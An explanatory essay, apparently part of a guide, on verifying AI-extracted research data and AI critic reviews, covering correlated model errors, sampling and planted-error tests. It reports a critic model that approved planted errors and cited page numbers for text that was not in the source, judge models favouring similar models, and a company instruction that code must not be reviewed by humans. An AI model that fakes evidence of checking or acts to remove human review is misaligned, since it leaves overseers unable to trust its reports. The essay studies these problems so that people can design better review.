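A flag is useful only if somebody can find out whether it is right. For example, Qazinform reports that Sebastian Pios, a chemist in Hangzhou, was using a model to predict boiling points, and its predictions kept disagreeing with a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong, but the original papers showed that the errors were in the database. He could check because the papers were available and each disagreement concerned a specific number.

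An audit by SAI Labs is much harder to interpret. Its AI agents extracted the main claims from 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, then downloaded the supporting materials and reran experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

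Those numbers could mean that many of the papers are wrong, or that the agents failed to reproduce correct results because they misread the claim, set up the software badly, lacked the computing power or couldn't get the data. Readers need the agents' code, their settings and a log of each run to tell these explanations apart. If an auditor withholds them, the author can show that her own script still gives the published number, but can't find out why the auditor's script doesn't. If the author withholds her data, the auditor can't find out why her result differs from his, and outsiders can't judge either side.

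A critic model's review needs an audit trail as much as the original analysis does. The trail should include the files the critic received, the exact model and prompt, every flag it raised and any code it ran. If an auditor publishes only the confirmed errors, readers can't calculate what share of the flags were correct.

Anyone with the paper can confirm a flag that a percentage in the text doesn't match the table, but settling a claim that the authors dropped the wrong participants requires the raw data. Son and colleagues excluded from SPOT any error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, so its scores don't show how well a critic would do with access to the researcher's files.

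Authors are usually best placed to check an AI reviewer's criticisms before publication, because they have all the material behind the paper. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. The 35% is encouraging because authors have no obvious reason to invent errors in their own work, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms they had to read or how many errors remained.

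### Critics for data analyses and extracted values

There is little evidence on how well critic models review data analyses, and most of it comes from related tasks. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* tests an agent that carries out clinical analyses, and compares its work with a public dataset and a validated script from a published eye study. The paper does not test a critic, but the same materials would make a good test for one. An experimenter could change one step of the validated script and check whether a critic identifies the error. They could also submit the unchanged script to count false alarms.

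*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* offers a closer comparison. Models judged how far flaws in a study's design might have distorted its results, and they were less accurate and stricter than human reviewers. They often compared the study with an ideal one that nobody could have carried out, and they had trouble when the text omitted information. The paper suggests using them as a second or third reviewer, to point out where people may have been too lenient.

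A critic model will probably be just as strict about the researcher's pooled estimate. Its review may include the complaint that the original experiments should have used more animals, which is true but not something she can change. She can reduce such complaints by asking only for faults that would change the estimate, such as a problem with clustering, and for what she should rerun to see the effect of each.

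At the end of PlotExtract, a model compares the original and redrawn plots. This is the nearest thing to a tested critic for extracted values, but Polak and Morgan didn't measure how many bad extractions it caught. A critic that checks each value separately might catch smaller errors, but it would have to read each bar itself and can make the same mistakes as the model that extracted the values.

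A critic that has only the table of values can't even do that. It can detect values that break a rule, such as a rising survival curve, but if it reports that a value "appears accurate", it has checked only whether the value is plausible.

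## When agreement between checkers is evidence

The researcher could have her 2,000 values checked twice, by two people, two models or one of each. How much the second check adds depends on whether both checkers miss the same mistakes. The checkers' errors are independent if one is just as likely to miss a mistake whether or not the other missed it, and correlated if they tend to go wrong on the same items.

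Suppose 250 values are wrong and each checker finds 60% of them. The first checker misses 100. If the two checkers' misses are independent, the second finds 60 of those 100, and 40 remain. If the second misses exactly what the first missed, all 100 remain. The second checker's detection rate is 60% either way, so testing each checker separately can't distinguish the two cases. Most real pairs probably fall in between. For example, a second checker who finds 30% of what the first missed leaves 70 errors.

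### Accepting a value when two models agree

A low-effort way to use two models is to have both read every figure, accept the values they agree on, and check the rest by hand. This works well if the models' wrong answers tend to differ. A bar's height can be misread as many different values, so two models that misread it for unrelated reasons will rarely give the same number.

Eight of the sixteen models gave the same wrong reading, 4, for the PlotGround bar of 4.99, and three read it as 5. Of the 120 possible pairs of models, 28 agreed on 4 and three agreed on 5, so 28 of the 31 agreeing pairs would have led the researcher to accept a wrong value. If she counted readings within 5% of each other as agreeing, the model that answered 4.2 would also match the eight that answered 4, and 36 of the 39 agreeing pairs would be wrong.

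Zhang and colleagues chose this bar to illustrate a failure, so these fractions don't estimate how often agreement misleads. The rule still does some good here, because with exact matching the other 89 pairs disagree and the bar goes to a person. If she had used a single model, 13 of the 16 would have given her a wrong value with no warning.

### How often models make the same mistake

Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of how alike their errors are, because accurate models agree on most items simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that corrects for this:

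k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. For two models that are each right 87.5% of the time, the expected share is 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.781. If the observed share is 0.90, k is about 0.54. Independent errors give 0, and identical patterns of right and wrong answers give 1.

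This formula counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so it is no use for judging an agreement rule. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a version that counts them as disagreement and also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. By that measure, leading models' mistakes have grown more alike as the models have become more capable.

They also found that models judging answers without an answer key favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but that model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 67% and 51%. A critic model may therefore be too lenient with an analysis from a model like itself.

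Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't necessarily independent evidence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, answered by 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

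Models were already making the same errors as one another in 2024, and they still do. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, which may mean that the answer key is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

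That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody can identify the best model without an answer key, and weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. The researcher can make more use of the fact that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Counting votes didn't recover those right answers, but a person with a way of recognising them could, as the researcher can by measuring a bar when models disagree about it.

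Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often checkers will agree on a wrong reading of a chart. With only three wrong options, checkers often pick the same one even when their mistakes are unrelated, whereas someone who misreads a bar could report almost any number. Checkers are most likely to agree on a wrong number when something in the chart suggests it, such as a nearby tick mark or a legend that is easy to read the wrong way round.

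### Two models extracting data for a review

*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* measured accuracy separately for items on which two models agreed and items on which they disagreed. The models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, have since been replaced. They extracted 23 items from each of 17 clinical trial publications, and individually they were right 89% and 90% of the time.

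GPT-4 Turbo and Claude agreed on 342 of the 391 items, and 94% of the agreed answers were right. On the 49 items where they differed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Flagging GPT-4 Turbo's answers whenever Claude disagreed would therefore catch about 29 of its errors and miss about 21. Both the detection rate and the flag precision (the share of flagged answers that were wrong) are a little under 60%.

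The agreed answers had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.92, which suggests that nearly all the hidden errors were omissions. Comparing two tables can't reveal a bar that is missing from both.

The models then saw each other's answers to the 49 disputed items and reconsidered. They came to agree on 25, and 76% of those answers were right, compared with 94% of the answers they had agreed on from the start. The disputed items were harder, so the models' influence on each other may not explain the whole gap. But a user who trusted both kinds of agreement equally would skip 25 checks and accept about six wrong answers.

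Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes still overlap. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21, not counting partly correct answers. Both models were wrong on 15 of the same fields, compared with about 25 × 21 / 384 = 1.4 if their errors had been independent.

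Some of that overlap may come from fields that would be hard for anyone, or from mistakes in the reference values, which people extracted. The counts also don't show whether the two wrong answers matched, and an agreement rule fails only when they do. The paper's main argument for using two models is that at least one was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the categories in its table add up to 339 (88.3%).

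The next table shows how such overlap could affect the researcher if two models each misread 250 of her 2,000 values. The middle row is only an illustration, because it combines rates from different studies. It assumes that the second model also misreads 60% of the values the first gets wrong, as with GPT-5.2, and that both give the same wrong number in 60% of those shared errors, as in the first set of questions Kim and colleagues used.

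| How the two models err | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, never giving the same wrong number | 1,531 | 0 | 469 |
| On 150 of the same values, giving the same number for 90 | 1,650 | 90 | 260 |
| Identically | 1,750 | 250 | 0 |

The pair that makes identical errors looks best by agreement rate alone. It agrees on every value, so there are no disputes to review and all 250 errors stay in the data. The independent pair disagrees on almost a quarter of the values, and checking those at thirty seconds each would take nearly four hours.

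She can also use more models and require more of them to agree. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, had small open models decide whether each of 1,020 trial abstracts tested a drug. When two of three models had to agree, the typical trio reached a decision on 99.8% of the abstracts, and 92.9% of those decisions were correct. When all three had to agree, it reached a decision on only 76.1%, but 98.2% of those were correct. The stricter rule cuts the number of accepted errors from about 72 to about 14 and leaves a person about 240 abstracts to read. This is a demanding test of the rule because, with only two possible answers, any two models that are both wrong agree. The stricter rule would still accept an error that all three models make, such as rounding a value to the same tick mark.

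### Asking the same model again

Running one model several times is easier than finding a second model, and *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) tests how much repeated runs help. The method extracts the data from the same chart up to 20 times and matches the rows and columns of the resulting tables by their labels. It drops labels that appear in fewer than a fifth of the tables, then takes the median of the readings for each cell. If five runs read a bar of 22 as 21.6, 22.5, 21.9, 22.3 and 2.2, the median is 21.9, which is close to the true value despite the misplaced decimal point in the last reading.

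Running five models repeatedly on 1,000 charts drawn from World Bank data raised their scores by 0.8 to 8.1 points out of 100. The score counts labels as well as numbers. Llama 4 Scout's gain came mainly from recovering omitted values, because a point that the model skips in one run may turn up in another. Its share of missing points fell from 28.3% to 21.8%.

Switching to a better model helped far more than running the same model repeatedly. The biggest gain from repeated runs raised Seed 1.6 Flash's score from 35.1 to 43.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 in a single run. The repeated Seed runs also cost more, at $14.63 for the whole set of charts, compared with $11.09 for a single Gemini run.

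The spread between runs is only a weak guide to which values to doubt. Berkane and colleagues measure spread as the median distance of the readings from their median, divided by that median. Suppose five runs read the bar of 4.99 as 4, 4, 4, 4.2 and 5. The median is 4, the distances from it are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, and the median distance is 0. The measured spread is therefore 0, the lowest possible, even though the median reading is wrong. Across the World Bank charts, a larger spread went with lower accuracy, but the rank correlation was only between −0.30 and −0.37. Berkane and colleagues warn that repetition can reinforce a mistake the model makes consistently.

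Repetition looks more useful in *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, where three models each classified 105 cases of gum disease in three separate sessions. The models made four errors in grading the disease, all in cases where one session had disagreed with the other two. But four errors are very few, and the models worked from standardised written summaries, which are harder to misread than charts.

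In *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, human reviewers and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether papers contained certain information. One run of the model agreed with the reviewers on 63% of the judgements, and three runs combined agreed on 66%. If the model's interpretation of the questions differed from the reviewers', it probably did so in every run.

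### Making the errors less alike

Using another developer's model helps less than one might expect. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, two models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer, but only by 2.2 percentage points on one set of questions and 6.6 on the other. Sharing a basic architecture added 7.6 points on the second set. On the first set, raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of sharing a company. Choosing the two best models from different developers is still sensible because they make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to catch by comparing their answers.

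A checker that uses a different method makes errors for different reasons. A program that measures pixel positions doesn't round values to the nearest tick mark, though it may trace the wrong colour or misread a digit on the axis. Like an overlay, it can't test an axis limit or legend that it takes from the model.

People and models also have different weaknesses. Courvoisier and colleagues had both extract the number of patients in each trial. When an abstract gave only group sizes, which had to be added up, individual people's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points and individual models' by 3 to 6. A model is therefore useful for checking a person's sums, and a person with digitising software is useful for checking values a model has read from a bar chart.

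Giving checkers different sources can make them even less likely to share errors. In *VeriSciQA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 100 questions about scientific figures from an older collection, for which a vision-language model had written the answers while looking at the figures. They found 37 faulty, including 19 in which the question or answer didn't match the figure. They argue that having a second model check such answers against the same figure is unreliable, because both models may hallucinate the same detail.

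Their system instead starts with a paper's paragraphs about a figure. A text model turns each claim into a question and an answer without seeing the figure, and a vision-language model adds three wrong options. After some checks on the text, a vision-language model answers the question from the figure and its caption. The system keeps the question only if this answer matches the text model's. Of 261,116 questions, 55,372 passed the text checks, and 20,272 of those also passed the figure check.

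The reasoning behind this is good, because a model that misunderstands a sentence and a model that misreads a bar have little reason to arrive at the same wrong answer. But the small number of surviving questions doesn't prove that the errors are independent. The figure check rejected 63% of the questions that reached it, and it probably rejected some correct answers because the vision-language model misread the figure. Measuring independence would require counting how often both models give the same wrong answer.

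The researcher can check a whole figure against one sentence of text. If, according to the paper, treated animals scored higher in both weeks, a table that swaps the treated and control groups must be wrong, even though bars drawn from it overlay the original perfectly. The check is less useful for individual values, because authors seldom write out every number they plot. It also can't reveal mistakes they made before plotting, since the text and the figure usually come from the same data.

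The model has to read the figure without seeing the paper's text. Otherwise, it may take the number from the text, and the two values will agree because one was copied from the other.

### A person who has seen the model's answer

A person's reading of a chart is independent of the model's if she would have written down the same number whatever the model had answered. Showing her the model's number first can make her reading depend on it. If she accepts the model's value of 21.5 for a bar but would also have accepted 22.5, her agreement adds little evidence that 21.5 is right, even if she looked carefully.

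Seeing the answer first matters more when the check relies more on judgement. If a checker looks up a bar's value in the paper's data table and finds 22.0, it makes no difference that she saw 21.5 first. Measuring the bar with software leaves her less freedom than judging by eye, but she still chooses which bar to click on. Judging a choice of statistical model leaves her the most freedom, and a persuasive explanation can affect her verdict before she has thought of an alternative.

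The PlotGround reviewers measured each value before comparing it with the proposed answer. In the knee-surgery study, by contrast, the doctor who had verified the reference values also graded the models' answers, and he could see the outputs while grading. He may have been more generous with answers that were arguably equivalent to the reference than someone who had to extract the field again from the paper.

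In a less obvious case, from Courvoisier and colleagues, two people had classified each abstract and a third had settled disagreements. In 88 cases, at least four models agreed on a different answer, so a fourth person looked again and sided with the models in 38. This is a good use of the models, because it sent a person back to cases that deserved a second look. But that person could read the models' reasons, so an independent reviewer might have sided with the models in a different number of cases.

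The recheck was also one-sided, because the fourth person looked only at cases where the models had contradicted the people. Any correction could only raise the models' measured accuracy. If the people and the models had made the same mistake on an abstract, nobody rechecked it, and their shared answer still counts as correct. The researcher will have the same problem if she rechecks only the values where she and the model differ. Her corrected data will agree more closely with the model's, whether or not the values they agreed on from the start are right.

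## Designing a review process and measuring what it misses

To find out whether the values she and the model agree on are right, the researcher has to check some of those too, but not all. A random sample of the whole table lets her estimate how many errors it contains, including those nobody has flagged. The sample size she needs depends mainly on how low an error rate she wants to demonstrate, and hardly at all on the size of the table.

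### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of the values is wrong and she draws n of them at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, she sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p, which is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If she checks 300 values and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, or at most about 20 errors among the 2,000 values. If she checks 100 and finds none, the limit is 3%, or 60 errors. The "95%" means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 300 would contain no errors at most 5% of the time.

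This assumes that she notices every wrong value in the sample. If she finds only 60% of errors, the average for people checking spreadsheets, her chance of finding an error in a randomly chosen value is 0.6p. Finding no errors in the sample then limits 0.6p to 1%, so p could be as high as 1.7%, or about 33 errors. If she finds only 30% of errors, p could be as high as 3.3%.

The rule works better as a final test, after other checks have removed most of the errors. It isn't much use on a model's raw output. At the error rate of the best model in the PlotGround test, 300 values would contain about 37 errors at a tolerance of ±5%. If she found all 37, she could conclude only that the rate is probably between 9% and 17%, and it could be higher if she missed some.

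If she finds errors in the final test and corrects them, she needs a new sample to test the corrected table. But she can't keep drawing samples until one comes out clean. If 2% of the values are wrong, a sample of 100 has no errors 13% of the time, so in five attempts she has a better than even chance of getting at least one clean sample.

### Spreading the sample over the figures

Checking many values from one figure is convenient, because she opens the figure and calibrates its axes only once. It is also a good way to miss the worst errors. Suppose each of the 100 figures supplies 20 values, and the model misread an axis in five of them, which makes 100 values wrong. If she checks all 60 values from three randomly chosen figures, the chance that she avoids all five faulty figures is

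(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) = 86%.

If she instead checks one value from each of 60 figures, she misses the problem only if all five faulty figures are among the 40 she didn't open. The chance of that is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.9%.

If she chose 60 values at random, regardless of figure, she would miss the problem between 4% and 5% of the time. Picking one value at random from every figure also takes 60 readings. The rule of three still applies, because spreading the sample evenly across the figures never raises the chance of missing every error.

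Checking a sample of the extracted rows cannot reveal missing rows, which are common. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested models on extracting data for meta-analyses and found that their output was mostly correct, but that all of them left out key information. Customised prompts raised the share of information they recovered by up to 15%. To measure omissions, the researcher has to sample whole figures and compare the number of marks in each with the number of rows extracted from it.

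She can also spend more of her time on suspicious values and still estimate the total number of errors, provided she samples the rest. Suppose a critic model flags 400 values. She checks a random half of those and finds 60 errors, then samples 100 of the other 1,600 and finds five. The flagged group contains about 60 × 2 = 120 errors and the unflagged group about 5 × 16 = 80, or 200 in all. If she had checked only flagged values, she would not have known about the errors in the unflagged group.

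### Planting errors to test the reviewer

The 60% detection rate comes from spreadsheets, but the researcher can measure her own. A colleague changes 20 values in a copy of the table, keeps a list of the changes and gives her the copy to review. Suppose she finds 12 of the 20 planted errors, along with 30 errors that the model made. If the model's errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, she has found about 60% of them, so the table contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50 and about 20 remain. The colleague then restores the 20 original values so that the test doesn't leave new errors in the data.

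Planting 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of the total number of real errors. Finding 12 of the 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 36% to 81%, so the total could be between 37 and 83. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow that range to between 43 and 60. Both ranges for the total are slightly too narrow because they ignore the role of chance in how many real errors the reviewer found.

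The choice of planted errors matters more than their number. If she finds 60% of the planted errors and 30 real ones, she would estimate that there were 50 real errors. But if she caught only 30% of the real errors, there were 100. The best planted errors imitate mistakes that the extraction model really makes. She can run the model on a few figures whose authors deposited their data, collect its wrong answers and have the colleague plant similar ones by moving values to the nearest tick, swapping groups and deleting rows. Calculating a detection rate for each kind of error would show her which ones her review is bad at finding.

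The same test works on a critic model. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into data that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a model to check the result. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells that the researchers had made wrong by swapping two columns or swapping rows. It recognised only one of four random pieces of text as unrelated to the source, and for two of the others it gave page numbers for where the text supposedly appeared.

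Newer models would probably do better, but the false page numbers are a useful warning, because a reviewer who saw a page number beside each approved cell would naturally assume that the model had checked that page. A user can test her own critic for this in an hour, and should do so before relying on its approval.

### Correcting the estimate instead of every value

Sampling tells the researcher how many errors remain but leaves them in the table. If all she needs is the pooled estimate, she can measure how far the model's errors shift it and correct for that. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. For an average, it takes one line:

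corrected average = average of all the model's values + average of (checked value − model's value) in the sample.

Suppose her 2,000 values form 1,000 pairs of treated and control bars, ten pairs per figure, and she takes a plain average of the standardised differences. The model's values give an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.44 after the script allows for clustering. She then measures one random pair in each figure. Her differences are 0.04 larger than the model's on average, because the model tended to cut off tall treated bars at the last tick, so the corrected estimate is 0.31 + 0.04 = 0.35.

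The correction adds its own uncertainty. If the gaps between her differences and the model's have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2 / √100 = 0.02. Combining this with the original standard error of about 0.066 gives roughly √(0.066² + 0.02²) = 0.069. The correction removes the bias, and the new interval, from 0.21 to 0.49, is barely wider than the original.

The method requires a random sample and accurate measurements, which she has to take without seeing the model's values. If she sees them and her readings shift towards them, the correction will be too small. The model's errors don't have to be small or cancel out, because a poor model only makes the interval wider.

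The correction can also fail when errors are rare but very large. If one pair in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of 1,000, a sample of 100 pairs misses it 90% of the time, and the correction then looks small and precise. She should remove impossible values with a script first. The correction also can't account for pairs the model left out, and it doesn't fix individual values, so if she later publishes the table, she will pass those errors on to anyone who uses it.

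### How PlotGround's reviewers divided the work

The audit of PlotGround's draft questions, in which people remeasured every value, is a good process for a small team to copy. Four people each took about 300 of the 1,205 questions. A question went to a fifth person if the reviewer's measurement differed by more than 2% or the reviewer couldn't read the target. The fifth person received 131 questions, about 11% of the total.

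Zhang and colleagues report that the fifth reviewer measured the figure again and, unlike the first four, also examined the source data and the steps that had produced the answer from them. The 2% threshold determined only which questions got this more thorough check, not which were rejected.

Most questions had only one human reviewer, but the design makes up for much of that. The proposed answers came from data tables, while the reviewers read the figures, so a reviewer's mistake would rarely match a mistake in the answer. The researcher and her model both read the figure, so the same procedure protects her less. Zhang and colleagues report no planted errors, so nobody knows what share of bad questions the four reviewers would have let through.

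She would also have far more disputes. Even with the best model, the same threshold would send about 524 of her 2,000 values to a second person, compared with about 250 at 5%. She should choose the threshold based on how much error she can accept in her estimate.

### Trials of a model's extraction with a human checker

Teams that prepare systematic reviews have tested complete processes against each other. Gartlehner and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human-only data extraction within six ongoing reviews, covering 9,341 items from 63 studies. The assessors didn't know which process had produced the results. The models, all versions of Claude, are now several generations old.

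| | Model with human checker | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of reported items correctly extracted | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted items that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The two processes were about equally safe, and omissions were the most frequent error in both. The items that either process returned were almost always right. The human checkers apparently tended to overlook missing items, as anyone does who works through a table row by row. At a major-error rate of 2.5%, 2,000 values would still contain about 50 major errors after a person had checked them.

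The two processes gave matching answers on only 77.2% of the items. Their accuracy rates imply that both were right on at least 80%, so some of the mismatches were between two acceptable answers. If a team sends every disagreement to a third person, that person will spend some time on differences that don't matter.

Smaller studies had similar results. In a pilot for *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers were right 85% of the time with a model's output and 80% without it, and took 83 seconds per task with it and 114 without. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* also reports better results when people corrected a model's extraction, but it too had only two participants, who handled ten studies each. The evidence is still limited. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic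 literature reviews* searched for studies published since January 2025 and, by May 2026, had found only seven that met its criteria.

Other researchers have asked whether a model could replace one of two human extractors. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of two tools with data that two people had extracted from 30 articles. Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, recovered 92% of the data, and 92% of what it returned was correct. ChatGPT did slightly worse. Those rates may be good enough for a second extractor if a person resolves the disagreements, but not for an extractor working alone.

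Extraction without a human checker can be much worse. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, average accuracy was 73%, and no study's data were extracted entirely correctly. A quarter of the extracted costs were wrong.

Studies disagree about which kinds of data a reviewer with limited time should check. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) tested a model on ultrasound reports and found it right on 92.7% of numbers but only 77.3% of categories. The paper recommends that rules check dates and numbers, with people reviewing only the exceptions, and that people verify every category and text field. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* found that numbers were less accurate than text, and concludes that people still have to extract them. A number in an ultrasound report is usually printed next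 to its name, whereas one in a trial report may be among dozens of similar numbers in a table, or shown in a figure without being printed at all. Researchers therefore can't assume that fields extracted reliably in another project will be reliable in theirs, and have to run a small pilot on their own data.

A larger trial may improve the evidence on newer models. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a planned comparison on 100 trials of treatments for children. In one arm, one person will extract the data and another will verify them. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 will extract the data and a person will verify them. A senior researcher who doesn't know which arm is which will then settle the differences, but nobody will check the items on which the arms agree.

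The same team plans to give Claude its own extractions again, including some with known errors, to see whether it finds them. Using real errors is better than planting them. But these errors all showed up as disagreements between the two arms, so the test will leave out errors on which both arms agreed.

To avoid automation bias, some teams have had people extract the data before an AI checks it, though this saves none of the extraction work. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people found and extracted every comparison from the papers. GPT-4 then located the evidence for each one, compared the numbers with the source and reported whether it agreed. A person settled any disagreement.

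### What Cochrane and RAISE expect

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. The researcher's values are outcome data, so one model and one hurried reader wouldn't satisfy that rule.

Official guidance on AI is newer and more general. Flemyng (2025) sets out a joint position for Cochrane and three other organisations in the field, based on recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). Authors who use AI remain accountable for the content, methods and findings of their review, so they are responsible for a wrong pooled estimate even if a model read the figures. Cochrane adds that they must report their use of AI openly and ensure it doesn't compromise the review's rigour.

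She can use these principles to decide how many values to check, though they don't specify a number. Slides on RAISE from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend considering the potential impact of a model's errors and how closely people will oversee it when judging whether it performs well enough. An error rate of 5% may be fine for listing the countries where trials took place but far too high for estimating the difference between two bars of nearly equal height.

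The guidance is also still changing. A new version of RAISE was in development in September 2025. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane issued guidance in March 2026 on using AI at each stage of a review, and that it chose two tools from 48 submissions for further study. Cochrane stressed that this was not an endorsement.

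### When output grows faster than reviewers

A well-designed review process can still fail if there is too much to review. Software companies faced this problem before most researchers did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026.

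The company reached its target after ten months. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human review also became shallower. The share of pull requests that received at least one reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers evidently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved the extra pull requests with little scrutiny.

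The study's measures showed no collapse in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that the AI reviewers were effective, or that much of the earlier human review had found little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and long-term problems, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

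The result is even less reassuring for data analysis. A faulty program may crash or annoy a customer, and somebody then reports it. A bar misread as 4 instead of 4.99 stays in a published average because it causes no problem that would lead anyone to recheck it, so a researcher could learn almost nothing from a low rate of later corrections.

Some developers have concluded that people should stop reviewing code altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person must stay accountable for every change. Reviewers who can sample have an option between these two. With 2,000 values to review, a person learns more about the other 1,800 by carefully checking 200 at random than by clicking through all of them.

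The researcher should therefore decide how much to extract based on the hours she has. Adding 400 figures would cost only about $80 and would narrow her confidence interval. But if the model tends to underestimate treated bars, the extra figures would make her estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

### A process for the 2,000 values

The table shows one way to combine these methods. The time estimates assume two minutes per figure for steps 4 and 6, thirty seconds for each of about 260 disputed values in step 5, and a 400-line script.

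| Step | Her time | Errors it targets | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question, units, tolerance and statistical model, and show them to a statistician | 1 hour | Right answer to the wrong question; ignored clustering | A mistake the statistician also makes |
| 2. Have an agent look for deposited data and vector files, and use them where they exist | A few minutes | Imprecise readings | A wrong column; a table that disagrees with its figure |
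| 3. Run a script that looks for impossible values | A few minutes | Misplaced decimal points; rising survival curves | Wrong values that look plausible |
| 4. Compare the axes, legend and number of marks in every figure with the table | 3 hours 20 minutes | Misread scales; swapped groups; omitted and invented values | One misread bar among twenty |
| 5. Have a coding agent measure the bars, and settle its disagreements with the first model | 2 hours 10 minutes | Single misread bars; values moved to a tick | Errors that both readings share |
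| 6. Measure one random pair per figure without seeing the table | 3 hours 20 minutes | Whatever the earlier steps missed | Rare errors outside the sample; her own misreadings |
| 7. Read and rerun the script, and ask a critic model for faults that would change the estimate | 2 to 4 hours | Bugs; departures from the plan; conclusions that are too strong | A fault that she and the critic both accept |

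The whole process takes 12 to 14 hours. Glancing at every value would take almost 17 hours, and she still wouldn't have checked the script or know how many errors she had missed. The coding agent would cost about $816 at its price in the PlotGround test. A second vision-language model would cost $20 or less, but it is more likely to move the same bars to the same ticks as the first.

Step 4 is the best place for planted errors, because it depends on her noticing things. A colleague could swap the groups in five figures, delete a row from ten others, and multiply the values by ten in another five. If she finds all of the multiplied values but only four of the ten missing rows, she should count the marks again.

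Step 6 shows how well the earlier steps worked. Suppose they left 90 wrong values in the table, as in the earlier illustration of two models with overlapping errors. Her 200 measurements would then reveal about nine of them, which suggests an error rate between 2% and 8%. If six of the nine come from logarithmic axes, she should remeasure every value on such an axis and draw a new sample. If the nine errors have nothing in common, she can leave the table as it is, use the sample to correct the pooled estimate, and publish the error rate with that estimate.

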